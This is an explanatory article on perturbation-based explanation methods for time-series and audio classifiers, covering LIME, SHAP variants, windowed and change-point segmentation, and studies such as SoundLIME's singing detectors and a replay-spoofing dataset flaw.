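# Segment-based explanations of time-series and audio classifiers

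## How a perturbation explainer breaks a signal into parts

Segment-based explanation methods aim to identify which parts of a signal affect a trained model's output. The signal can be any series of measurements in time order, such as a sound recording, a heart trace or a log of electricity use. The model can be a classifier, which assigns the signal to a category, or a forecaster, which predicts its next values. A perturbation explainer cuts the signal into parts, replaces some of them, runs the model on the altered copies and compares the outputs. It uses the differences to compute an importance score, or attribution, for each part. The explainer uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so the literature calls the model a black box.

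Most of this work builds on two general-purpose methods, LIME and SHAP. Researchers later adapted them to signals, where the user has to make choices that are almost automatic for text. Changing these choices can change which moments the explanation highlights and how faithful it is, meaning how well it identifies what the output depends on. These two effects are easy to confuse, but explanations that highlight entirely different moments can be equally unfaithful.

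### Why single samples make poor units

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. *Introduction to speech recognition* (2024) gives the usual rate as 44,100 of these samples per second, though some recordings use 8,000. An explainer that scored each sample would therefore return tens of thousands of scores for one second of ordinary audio. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, argued that no user can be expected to understand a prediction from hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if the user can see every weight.

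Neighbouring samples in a signal are strongly correlated. If an explainer alters one sample, the surrounding samples still indicate the shape of the wave, so the output may barely change even when the model relies heavily on that moment. *AudioMNIST* (2018), a study of networks that classify spoken digits, gives this redundancy as a possible reason for its results. Altering randomly scattered samples roughly preserves a waveform's overall shape as long as enough samples in each neighbourhood remain untouched. The paper leaves testing this explanation to later work.

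A single audio sample is too short to mean anything to a listener. At 44,100 samples per second, it lasts about 23 millionths of a second. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2017) adapted LIME to audio as SoundLIME in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis*. They found that a part should last at least 100 milliseconds to be clearly audible, which is 2,205 samples at their rate of 22,050 samples per second.

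Perturbation explainers split a signal into components, each of which they switch on or off as a unit. A component made of consecutive time points is called a segment.

### LIME, step by step

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a given input. It approximates the model there with a simple formula, called the surrogate model, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

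The user begins by dividing the signal into d components. Mishra and colleagues, for example, cut one-second excerpts of music into ten segments of 100 milliseconds.

The explainer then draws many presence vectors. A presence vector, written z′, is a list of d ones and zeros, where a one keeps a component and a zero replaces it. For a signal of four segments, (1, 0, 1, 0) keeps the first and third and replaces the other two. A vector of all ones stands for the original signal. The 2016 version of LIME randomly picks how many components to keep, then which ones. According to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), the image version keeps each component independently with probability 1/2 and draws 1,000 vectors by default.

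Ten segments allow 1,024 different on/off vectors and thirty allow more than a billion, so the explainer often samples only a small fraction of them. A second run on the same signal samples different vectors and may return different weights. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists this instability among five recurring problems with LIME. It disappears when there are few enough components to try every vector. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020), for example, divides music into four to six instrumental sources, which allow only 16 to 64 vectors.

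Each presence vector becomes a perturbed signal z. For every time point t in segment j,

z(t) = z′ⱼ · x(t) + (1 − z′ⱼ) · r(t)

where x is the original signal and r is the replacement signal, for instance silence. The explainer runs the black-box model f on every perturbed signal and records the output f(z), typically the probability of the class under study. Nearly all the computing time goes into this step. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, put the cost of an explanation at about one model run per perturbed copy, with a negligible addition for fitting the surrogate.

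A copy in which little of the original survives is weak evidence about the model's behaviour near the original. LIME therefore gives each copy a closeness weight,

π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

where D is a measure of distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. The image version of LIME measures the distance between presence vectors, not between the inputs themselves, and Garreau and Mardaoui show that the weight then depends only on how many components are off. Carried over to audio, the rule gives a copy without 100 milliseconds of background hiss the same weight as a copy without the loudest note.

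The explainer now fits the surrogate by making the following weighted squared loss as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

The sum runs over all the perturbed copies. In each term, z is the perturbed signal and z′ its presence vector, f(z) is the black-box model's output, g(z′) is the surrogate's estimate of that output, and π(z) is the closeness weight. The surrogate is usually linear:

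g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d

Here w₀ is the intercept, and each other w is the weight of one component. LIME also adds a complexity penalty to the loss. Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of non-zero weights, and Mishra and colleagues kept the three most influential of their ten segments.

The fitted weights are the attributions. A segment's weight is positive if keeping the segment, rather than replacing it, tends to raise the output, and negative if it tends to lower the output. The size of the weight determines the segment's rank.

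### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from a problem in game theory: how to divide the winnings of a team fairly among its members. Applied to a signal, the components are the members and the model's output is the winnings. The explainer starts with every component replaced, restores them one at a time and notes how much the output changes at each step. A component's contribution may depend on which others are already back, so the calculation covers every possible order. The component's average contribution is its Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, give it as

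φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of component i, the sum runs over every set S of components that leaves out i, |S| is the number of components in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the components in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The number of sets doubles with each extra component, so explainers usually estimate the average. One way is to sample random orders, as *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) does with segments of multivariate time series. Another is Kernel SHAP, which uses the same presence vectors and the same linear surrogate as LIME but changes the weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns Shapley values if each pattern with k of its d components kept has the weight

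(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of patterns that keep exactly k components. For ten segments, and with the default settings of LIME's image version, the two schemes compare as follows.

| Segments kept, of ten | LIME weight | Kernel SHAP weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | infinite |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.100 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |

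LIME gives the most weight to copies that are mostly intact. Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to copies at both extremes, where a segment is either almost alone or almost the only one missing, because its separate effect is easiest to see there. The weights are infinite for the untouched signal and the fully replaced one, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. *shapr* (2025) explains that software can use a large constant, such as one million, in place of the infinite weights.

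Deriving the weights from fairness rules does not guarantee a better explanation of a sound. Lundberg and Lee counted their derivation as an advantage over LIME's weighting, which they called heuristic. In audio experiments, Bolaños and colleagues found that forcing the surrogate to match the model on a fully masked signal made the explanations markedly worse, so they dropped the constraint. They also found that LIME's closeness weights made no difference to their linear surrogate. They had replaced between 20 and 40 per cent of the signal in each copy, so the copies differed little in how close they were to the original.

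### A three-segment example

Suppose a signal has three segments and the model's output is 0.1, plus 0.6 if segment 2 is present, plus 0.2 if segment 3 is present. The explainer has no access to this rule, so it can only run the model on the eight combinations of present and absent segments and record the outputs.

| Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
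| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

In each of the four pairs of rows that differ only in segment 2, including that segment adds 0.6 to the output. The same comparison gives 0.2 for segment 3 and 0 for segment 1. The first row gives the intercept, 0.1. A linear surrogate with these weights reproduces all eight outputs, so weighting the patterns differently would not change the fit. LIME (without its complexity penalty) and SHAP therefore both assign 0, 0.6 and 0.2 to segments 1, 2 and 3.

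LIME and Shapley values give different scores once segments interact. Suppose the output is 0.9 when segments 2 and 3 are both present and 0.1 otherwise. Whichever of the two is restored second raises the output by 0.8, and each is second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4. LIME, with its default image weights, no penalty and all eight patterns in equal number, gives each of them about 0.62 and sets the intercept at about −0.40. Its surrogate then estimates 0.84 for the untouched signal, where the model's output is 0.9. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) also reports that the choice of weights has a large influence on how an explainer divides up non-linear effects. In this example, both methods still highlight segments 2 and 3 equally, and only the size of the scores differs.

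### Where to cut and what to put in the gap

The example took for granted where each segment begins and ends, and what a segment contains when it is "off". In text, spaces separate the words, and the explainer can delete a word because a text classifier accepts a sentence of any length. In images, software can trace visible regions by colour and edges, but an image model needs a value for every pixel, so the explainer has to fill a removed region with something. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, covered all but one region of a dog photograph with each region's average colour, and the classifier's confidence fell only from 83 to 77 per cent, but it fell to 9 per cent when they used black instead.

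A signal has no ready-made parts like the words in a text or the outlined objects in an image. Some words are visible in a waveform of speech, but *Some clues to build a sound analysis relevant to hearing* (2024) notes that the plot shows little about which frequencies are present. Sustained music or a day of temperature readings may have no obvious boundaries. In *LIMESegment*, Sivill and Flach (2022) treated three questions as open: how to choose meaningful parts of a time series, how to perturb them realistically, and which altered copies count as near the original.

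Where a cut falls matters because it can divide the pattern that the model detects. Garreau and Mardaoui tested LIME on an artificial detector that responded only when every pixel in a particular shape was lit. When the shape was split across p components, each received a weight of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, or about 0.5 for two components and 0.25 for three. (The figure is higher in the three-segment example, 0.62 out of 0.8, because the closeness weights have more influence when there are so few components.) Finer cuts can therefore make a decisive pattern look like several minor ones. For SHAP on time series, *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found that the number of segments matters more than the method used to place them.

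Deleting a segment would shorten the signal and shift everything after it, so explainers overwrite the segment with other values instead. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, name all zeros and the average of the input samples as the usual reference inputs for integrated gradients, a related method. Both still carry information. Zero is an ordinary reading on a thermometer, and in audio it is silence, which a model may have learned to recognise as a category. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, found that none of the three fillings they tried was neutral, and *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* showed that SoundLIME's explanations change with the filling. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every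 attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should report them alongside the scores.

### Spectrograms and deletion tests

Many audio models take a spectrogram as input instead of the waveform. A spectrogram is a picture of the signal's energy, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Software computes it by sliding a short window along the recording and measuring the energy at each frequency in each window. A mel-spectrogram spaces the frequencies roughly as human hearing does. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026), explanations of audio models typically apply methods adapted from images to these spectrograms.

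With a spectrogram, an explainer can remove a stretch of time, a frequency band, or a block limited in both. The units can still be too small, however. In *What are You Listening to?*, Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018) examined a singing detector whose input is a spectrogram of 1.6 seconds of music, with 115 time steps and 80 frequency bands, or 9,200 cells. They argued for scoring regions because a single cell lacks the context to be audible.

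Researchers often check an explanation with a deletion test. They replace the highest-ranked parts first and measure how fast the model's confidence falls. A steep early fall counts in the explanation's favour. In the additive three-segment example, replacing the segments in the correct order (2, 3, 1) lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.1, where it stays. The incorrect order 1, 3, 2 gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. Like the explainer, the deletion test needs a replacement signal, and it can favour an explanation merely because the explainer used the same one. García-Peguinho and colleagues avoided such tests for this reason.

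## Time windows of fixed length

The simplest way to divide a signal is to cut it into windows of one fixed length. If the windows lie end to end, each time point belongs to exactly one of them. A one-second recording, for example, splits into ten windows of 100 milliseconds. Sliding windows overlap. The explainer moves a window along the signal by a set distance, called the stride, and scores each position. With a stride of 50 milliseconds, a 100-millisecond window has 19 positions in the same recording, and most time points fall inside two of them.

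In both cases the user sets the length regardless of what the signal contains. The method therefore works on any signal, but a boundary may cut through the pattern that the model detects. Sliding windows lower this risk. In the example, any pattern of up to 50 milliseconds lies entirely within at least one window position. However, overlapping windows cannot all be components of one surrogate model, because switching one off would also remove part of its neighbours. Sliding methods therefore score each position separately.

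### LEFTIST

*Agnostic local explanation for time series classification* (Guilleme, Termier and colleagues, 2019) introduced LEFTIST, one of the first adaptations of LIME to time series. LEFTIST cuts the series into equal segments and then follows LIME's procedure. According to *TSHAP* (Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2025), LEFTIST can fill a removed segment with a constant, interpolated values or values from a random background series.

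*LEFTIST*, FZI's documentation of a public version of the method, gives defaults of ten segments and 1,000 perturbed copies. Ten segments have 1,024 possible on/off patterns, so trying all of them would take about as much computation as the default random sample. The user can choose LIME or SHAP for the fitting step.

### TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP

Trying every pattern soon becomes impossible for longer series. The first two windowed versions of SHAP reduce the number of components in different ways.

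*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) studied a fraud detector whose input is a bank customer's history of logins, payments and changes to account settings. TimeSHAP treats each recent event as a separate component and groups all older events into a single block. Its windows are therefore very unequal, since most hold one event and the block of older events may hold hundreds.

TimeSHAP works backwards from the most recent event to find where the block should end. At each step it splits the history into an older and a newer part and runs the model with both parts present, with each part alone and with neither. These four outputs give the exact Shapley value of the older part. The search stops once that value is within a set tolerance of zero, which is 0.025 in the main experiments.

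Bento and colleagues tested the grouping on 1,000 histories that the detector had flagged as fraud. The median number of components fell from 138.5 to 14. They allowed 32,000 patterns per explanation, enough to try every pattern for about 15 components or fewer. The share of histories within that limit rose from 10 to 58 per cent. Over ten repeated runs, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean. The explanations became more stable but still varied a good deal, and the test did not measure whether they became more faithful.

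In one history of 286 events, TimeSHAP grouped the oldest 277 together. It gave the highest score, 0.48, to a change in account settings four events before the payment under review, and only 0.001 to the payment itself. A login and further payments followed the settings change, a sequence that fraud analysts associate with stolen accounts.

In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2023) objected that the oldest part of a series is not always the least important. TimeSHAP checks the older part of each input only by its total score, so two old events with strong, opposite effects could cancel out and be hidden in the block.

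WindowSHAP makes no such assumption about age. It has three versions:

- **Stationary** WindowSHAP uses equal windows, the last of which may be shorter. It estimates a Shapley value for each window with Kernel SHAP and divides that value equally among the window's time points.
- **Sliding** WindowSHAP moves one window along the series. At each position it compares the inside of the window with everything outside it. Nayebi and colleagues added this version because equal windows may explain the points near a boundary poorly.
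- **Dynamic** WindowSHAP starts with the whole series as one window. It halves every window whose score exceeds a threshold, recalculates the scores and repeats until no window exceeds the threshold or the number of windows reaches a limit.

The dynamic version uses long windows for stretches with little influence on the output and short windows for influential ones, so their length varies. Like TimeSHAP, it can miss effects that cancel. If one half of a window raises the output and the other half lowers it by the same amount, the window scores about zero and the method never splits it. Nayebi and colleagues see this cancellation as an advantage because, they argue, it exposes windows that do not matter. That is true when the opposite scores are noise, but not when the model really responds to both halves.

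For hospital records with 62 variables and 120 hourly readings, Kernel SHAP took about 104 seconds and 90 gigabytes of memory. Merging every ten adjacent hours cut the processor time by 80 per cent.

Nayebi and colleagues also altered the highest-scored time points in 50 samples from each of three clinical datasets and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. WindowSHAP matched or beat Kernel SHAP and TimeSHAP in most comparisons, though on one dataset Kernel SHAP did slightly better in one of the two tests. The researchers had tuned each method's settings for each dataset, including the window lengths, so a user who picks a length without tuning may get worse results.

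### TSHAP

TSHAP, which Le Nguyen and Ifrim designed for series with a single variable, uses the same inside-against-outside split as Sliding WindowSHAP. It replaces the Kernel SHAP step with a short formula. The window is one player in the Shapley game and the rest of the signal is the other. Two players can join in only two orders, so four model outputs are enough for an exact value:

φ(w) = ½ · [ f(x) − f(x without w) + f(only w) − f(r) ]

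Here φ(w) is the score of window w, and f(x) is the output for the original signal. The term f(x without w) is the output after the explainer replaces w, f(only w) is the output after it replaces everything else, and f(r) is the output for the replacement signal alone.

Suppose the four outputs, in the order of the formula, are 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. Restoring the window first raises the output by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7, and restoring it last raises the output by 0.3, from 0.6 to 0.9. The window's score is the average of these gains, 0.25. The same calculation gives the rest of the signal 0.15, and the two scores add up to 0.4, the difference between the outputs for the original signal and the replacement.

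The first and last outputs are the same for every window, so each further window needs only two new model runs. For their synthetic series of 200 time points, Le Nguyen and Ifrim used windows of 20 points and a stride of 5. This gives 37 window positions and takes 76 model runs for one replacement signal. With several replacement signals, TSHAP averages the window's score over them.

TSHAP's scores are exact Shapley values only for the game with two players, and they can differ from the Shapley values of a game where every window is a separate player. Suppose the output is 0.1, plus 0.5 if windows A, B and C are all present, plus 0.2 if window D is present. The ordinary Shapley method splits the 0.5 equally among A, B and C, giving each about 0.17, so D ranks first with 0.2. TSHAP gives A, B and C 0.25 each, because removing any one of them loses the full 0.5, so D ranks last. The four TSHAP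 scores add up to 0.95, although the output changes by only 0.7. The two methods agree when windows act separately or in pairs, but they can highlight different moments when a prediction needs three or more windows together.

#### From windows to time points

TSHAP converts window scores into a score for each time point t:

φₜ = (1 / |Wₜ|) · Σ φ(w) / ℓ

where Wₜ is the set of windows that contain the point, |Wₜ| is their number, ℓ is the window length and the sum runs over the windows in Wₜ. In words, each window shares its score equally among its points, and each point takes the average of the shares it receives. When the stride is longer than one time point, TSHAP also interpolates scores for the positions it skipped.

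As an example without the interpolation, suppose a signal has 25 time points, and the output is 0.9 if points 11 to 15 are intact and 0.5 otherwise. A 10-point window with a stride of 5 has four positions. The two that contain points 11 to 15 score 0.4 each, or 0.04 per point, and the other two score zero.

| Time points | Windows that contain them | Score per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1–10 | 0 |
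| 6–10 | 1–10 and 6–15 | 0.02 |
| 11–15 | 6–15 and 11–20 | 0.04 |
| 16–20 | 11–20 and 16–25 | 0.02 |
| 21–25 | 16–25 | 0 |

The peak is in the right place, but the ten points around it also receive scores, even though they don't affect the model's output. Le Nguyen and Ifrim observed this spreading in their experiments and added a second version, TSHAP ROI (for "regions of interest"), to limit it. This version discards every window whose score is at most a tenth of the largest in absolute value. It then merges the remaining neighbouring windows into regions, scores each region with the same formula and divides that score equally among the region's points.

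#### How well TSHAP performs

Le Nguyen and Ifrim first tested the methods on a classifier they had written by hand, so they knew which points mattered. Each series was flat except for two bursts of a sine wave. The classifier counted the cycles in both bursts and checked whether the two frequencies added up to more than 60. The table gives results for 30 test series. Similarity measures how closely the scores match the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect match. Precision is the share of points marked relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant points that the method found.

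| Method | Similarity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSHAP, sliding windows | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| TSHAP ROI | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Sliding WindowSHAP | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Stationary WindowSHAP | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| LEFTIST | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

Sliding windows matched the correct scores better than equal windows did, but they marked more irrelevant points. TSHAP and Sliding WindowSHAP scored almost the same, as expected, because they split the signal in the same way. TSHAP took 6 seconds for the whole test set, Sliding WindowSHAP took 9 seconds, and Stationary WindowSHAP took almost nine minutes. Feature Ablation, a much cruder method that replaces each of ten segments once and records the change in output, also did well, reaching a similarity of 0.81 in 0.4 seconds.

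The results on real data were less clear. Le Nguyen and Ifrim used five public datasets and set the highest-scored tenth of each series to zero. TSHAP had the best average faithfulness score, 0.21, against 0.15 for Stationary WindowSHAP and 0.03 for random scores. On a dataset of wine measurements, however, TSHAP scored 0.06, below the 0.15 for random scores. The test itself is also questionable, because they argue in the same paper that zeros are often informative to a time-series classifier.

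The formula does not require fixed-length windows. In *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification*, Skandali (2026) applied it to segments that follow changes in the signal, arguing that windows of arbitrary length lose the signal's temporal structure.

### SoundLIME and the singing detectors

Researchers have also used equal windows to check whether an audio model uses the right part of a recording. Mishra and colleagues applied SoundLIME to two classifiers that decide whether a one-second clip of music contains singing. One was a decision tree, which applies a chain of yes/no rules and was right on 71.4 per cent of test clips. The other was a random forest, which combines many such trees and was right on 76.3 per cent. Always answering "singing" would have been right on 57.5 per cent, the share of test clips that contained singing.

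SoundLIME used its ten 100-millisecond segments and made 1,000 perturbed copies for each explanation. Mishra and colleagues published the three most influential segments, in descending order of influence, for each of four clips from the same song. The segments are numbered from 0 to 9.

| Clip | Segments with singing | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0–9 | 6, 7, 9 | 2, 0, 7 |
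| 178 | 0–9 | 9, 8, 4 | 9, 6, 0 |
| 58 | 0–3 | 6, 5, 3 | 0, 2, 6 |
| 124 | 6–9 | 0, 4, 6 | 6, 9, 8 |

Two of the clips contain singing throughout, so any segment SoundLIME picked from them would have contained a voice. In the other two, four of the decision tree's six top segments contained only instruments, compared with one of the random forest's six. Both models had correctly predicted singing. Mishra and colleagues concluded that the tree was untrustworthy despite its accuracy. After listening to the segments, they suggested that the tree might be reacting to the starts of loud instrumental notes.

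This is weak evidence against the tree. Six of the ten segments in each of these two clips have no singing, so picking six segments at random would give between three and four instrumental ones on average. The result is consistent with a tree that did not use the voice, but also with an explanation that was mostly noise. Mishra and colleagues did not remove the instrumental notes to see whether the tree's prediction changed.

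The segments were also short for these classifiers. Both models analysed sound in overlapping 200-millisecond frames, so each frame covered two segments. They then summarised the frames by their medians and standard deviations, which do not record when a sound occurred in the clip. The researchers had set the 100-millisecond minimum so that listeners could hear each segment, not to suit how the models process sound.

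### A fault in a replay-spoofing dataset

Chettri, Mishra and colleagues (2018) later applied SoundLIME to thousands of recordings, then altered the recordings to test what the explanations suggested. Their paper, *Analysing the Predictions of a CNN-Based Replay Spoofing Detection System*, examines a neural network trained to tell genuine speech from replay attacks, in which someone plays a recording of another person's voice to fool a system that identifies speakers. The researchers suspected that the network relied on a fault in its training data, the ASVspoof 2017 dataset.

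This suspicion had a precedent in *A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems*, where Chettri and Sturm (2018) found that genuine recordings in the dataset began with pure digital silence, which the replayed ones lacked. A detector could separate the two classes by this difference alone. Chettri and colleagues used a later version of the dataset, which the organisers meant to correct such faults.

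The network took a four-second spectrogram as input. Chettri and colleagues cut it into ten 400-millisecond segments and made 2,000 perturbed copies for each explanation. They explained every recording the network classified correctly with more than 70 per cent confidence, and counted how often each segment ranked first.

Of the 1,504 replayed recordings in the training set, the first segment ranked highest in 1,208 and the last in the other 296. The highest-ranked segment was also always the first or last for replayed recordings in the two held-out test sets. For genuine recordings, the highest-ranked segment varied more, but it was most often the ninth.

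The researchers then listened to 50 replayed recordings. In 36 of them, the first 400 milliseconds contained sounds resembling telephone keypad tones, usually together with speech. Many genuine recordings began without speech. The software repeated short recordings until they filled four seconds, so a copy of the opening could fall near the end. The last segment may therefore have mattered for the same reason as the first.

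Chettri and colleagues tested this interpretation with two interventions, measuring the effect by the equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts replayed recordings as often as it rejects genuine ones.

| Recordings | Development set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| Both ends of detected replays replaced | 34.1% | 29.8% |
| Start of missed replays trimmed | 5.9% | 7.8% |

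In the first intervention, they took the replayed recordings that the network had detected and overwrote the first and last segments with the mostly speech-free opening of one genuine recording. The error rate roughly tripled on one set and more than quadrupled on the other. In the second, they took the replayed recordings that the network had missed and trimmed the start so that speech began within the first 400 milliseconds. The error rate fell, as they had predicted, but the network detected few of them with high confidence (8 of 269 in the development set and 88 of 2,088 in the evaluation set).

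The interventions confirm that the ends of a recording strongly affect the network's decision. The singing study never established a similar effect for its decision tree. The interventions show less clearly which cue matters. Overwriting the ends removed the tones and speech but also inserted sound from a genuine recording, and either change could have caused the misclassification. Putting the same sound in two middle segments would have helped show how much the effect depended on its position. Trimming the start also shifted the rest of the recording earlier.

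The second intervention is not a practical defence either, because the researchers had to know which recordings were missed replays before they could trim them. They recommended removing the non-speech sections before and after the speech, so that a detector would have to learn the acoustic traces of replay. They did not retrain the network on data cleaned this way, so the study does not show how well the network would perform without the shortcut.

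## Segments set by change points and recurring shapes

Fixed windows can split a pattern such as a heartbeat. To avoid this, other explainers set segment boundaries based on the signal itself. Some place boundaries where the signal's behaviour changes, while others look for shapes that recur across a dataset or for stretches that affect the model's output.

### The penalised cost

A change point is a time at which the statistical behaviour of a signal shifts, for example its average level or its variability. Most detection methods combine a cost for each segment with a penalty for each cut. The cost measures how uneven a segment is. *Change Point Detection by Cross-Entropy Maximization* (2020) traces the earliest cost of this kind to 1954. It adds up the squared deviations from the segment's average:

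C(s) = Σ ( x(t) − x̄ₛ )²

where the sum runs over the time points in segment s, and x̄ₛ is the average of their values. The method then looks for the cuts that minimise

Σ C(s) + β · m

where the sum runs over the segments, m is the number of cuts and β is the penalty for each one. Without the penalty, the method could always reach a cost of zero by putting every time point in its own segment. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), which introduced a fast search method called PELT, describes a penalty proportional to the number of cuts as by far the most common choice.

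For the series 1, 1, 2, 2, 8, 8, 9, 9, the table gives the best segmentation for each number of cuts and its total cost under three penalties.

| Cuts | Best segments | Cost without penalty | Total, β = 0.5 | Total, β = 10 | Total, β = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | whole series | 100 | 100 | 100 | **100** |
| 1 | 1 1 2 2 / 8 8 9 9 | 2 | 2.5 | **12** | 202 |
| 2 | 1 1 / 2 2 / 8 8 9 9 | 1 | 2 | 21 | 401 |
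| 3 | 1 1 / 2 2 / 8 8 / 9 9 | 0 | **1.5** | 30 | 600 |

Any penalty below 1 gives four segments, any penalty between 1 and 98 gives two, and any higher penalty leaves the series whole. No penalty makes three segments the sole best answer. If the readings normally fluctuate by 1, the four-segment answer splits the series at noise. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes this as the usual result of too small a penalty. A user who does not know what penalty to set can use the method in *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) to run the detection over a whole range of penalties.

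The cost function also determines which changes the method can find. In the series 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, −3, 3, −3, an oscillation starts at the fifth value but the average stays at zero. The squared-deviation cost is 36 with or without a cut where the oscillation starts, so minimizing it gives no reason to cut there. A cost that fits both the average and the variance of each segment can detect the change.

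Skandali's thesis used PELT to split the series at change points and scored the segments with TSHAP's formula. Some segments were too long to be informative, so Skandali added a step that splits long segments again, in up to three rounds. The user therefore still has to choose a length threshold.

### LIMESegment

Sivill and Flach wanted each component to be a homogeneous stretch of the signal. Their explainer, LIMESegment, finds these stretches with a method called NNSegment, short for nearest-neighbour segmentation. Lecture slides from the University of Würzburg set out its steps:

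1. Slide a window of fixed length along the signal and compute the correlation between every pair of windows.
2. Link each window to the one it correlates with most strongly.
3. Group neighbouring windows as long as each one links to the next, and cut where a link leads elsewhere.
4. Merge groups with similar signal-to-noise ratios until the number of segments matches the number the user asked for.

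Correlation depends on shape but not height, so a window and a copy of it at twice the height have a correlation of 1. The links alone can therefore miss a change in level or loudness. The last step adds some of this information by dividing each window's average by its standard deviation. It compares this ratio with those of the windows before and after, and joins the window to the side with the closer ratio. A window with an average of 5 has a ratio of 5 if its standard deviation is 1, and 50 if its standard deviation is 0.1. The ratio would be of little use for a raw audio waveform because sound waves swing around zero, so loud and quiet passages would both have ratios near zero.

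LIMESegment fills a removed segment with a steady background frequency taken from the same signal. For LIME's closeness weights, it measures the distance between the signals with dynamic time warping instead of counting how many components are off. Dynamic time warping pairs the points of two signals in order, allows one point to pair with several, and takes the pairing with the smallest total difference. For the series 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0, the squared differences point by point add up to 2, but the warping distance is zero because the two peaks can be paired.

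With this distance, a copy that has lost only faint hiss stays close to the original. An ordinary point-by-point distance would also keep it close, since replacing a segment does not shift anything in time. The surrogate is a ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights.

#### How well LIMESegment performs

Sivill and Flach reported that LIMESegment outperformed earlier adaptations of LIME on a range of classification tasks. In *InteDisUX*, Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on 12 public datasets with five types of neural network, using the LIMESegment paper's measures of faithfulness and robustness. To measure faithfulness, they reversed the highest-ranked segment in time and recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell. To measure robustness, they checked how stable the explanation was when they added noise.

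LIMESegment had the best faithfulness score of the three LIME-based methods on 10 of the 12 datasets, and it beat LEFTIST on all 12. On a dataset of coffee measurements, for example, it scored 0.35, against 0.09 for LEFTIST and 0.18 for the third method, which uses fixed windows. It was also the most robust of the three on 11 datasets.

The faithfulness measure has two weaknesses. Reversing a long segment disturbs more of the signal than reversing a short one, and LIMESegment used only three segments per series, so its top segment could score well just because it was long. The measure can also miss important segments, because reversing a constant segment leaves it unchanged. If a model relies on the level of such a segment, an explanation that correctly ranks it first scores zero.

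Tran and colleagues also objected that three segments allow only eight different perturbed copies, so most of LIMESegment's 100 samples are duplicates. The duplicates do little harm, because the eight copies cover every on/off pattern. The bigger drawback is that three weights show only roughly where the evidence lies.

### TS-MULE's six segmentations

*TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) adapts LIME to forecasting models and compares six ways of dividing the input into segments. Three use the matrix profile, which records the distance between each window and its closest match elsewhere in the series. This distance is low for repeated patterns and high for unusual ones.

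| Segmentation | Where it cuts |
|---|---|
| Uniform | At equal intervals |
| Exponential | At growing intervals, so the most recent points share the longest segment |
| Slopes | Where the matrix profile changes most sharply |
| Bins-min | Where the matrix profile moves into a different band of values; a point covered by windows in several bands takes the lowest |
| Bins-max | As bins-min, but the point takes the highest band |
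| SAX | Where the signal itself moves into a different band of values |

SAX divides the range of values into bands and assigns each band a letter. A series encoded as a a a b b a c c c has four segments, one for each run of the same letter. The method starts with three bands and adds more until it has roughly the number of segments the user wants. The exponential scheme does the opposite of TimeSHAP, which keeps recent events separate and groups old ones.

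Schlegel and colleagues tested the six on two air-quality datasets with 24 time steps per input and one traffic dataset with 72, using three neural networks. They set the highest-scored points to zero and measured the increase in forecasting error. They then divided this increase by the increase from altering random points, because the number of segments affected how many points counted as highly scored. A ratio above 1 is better than chance.

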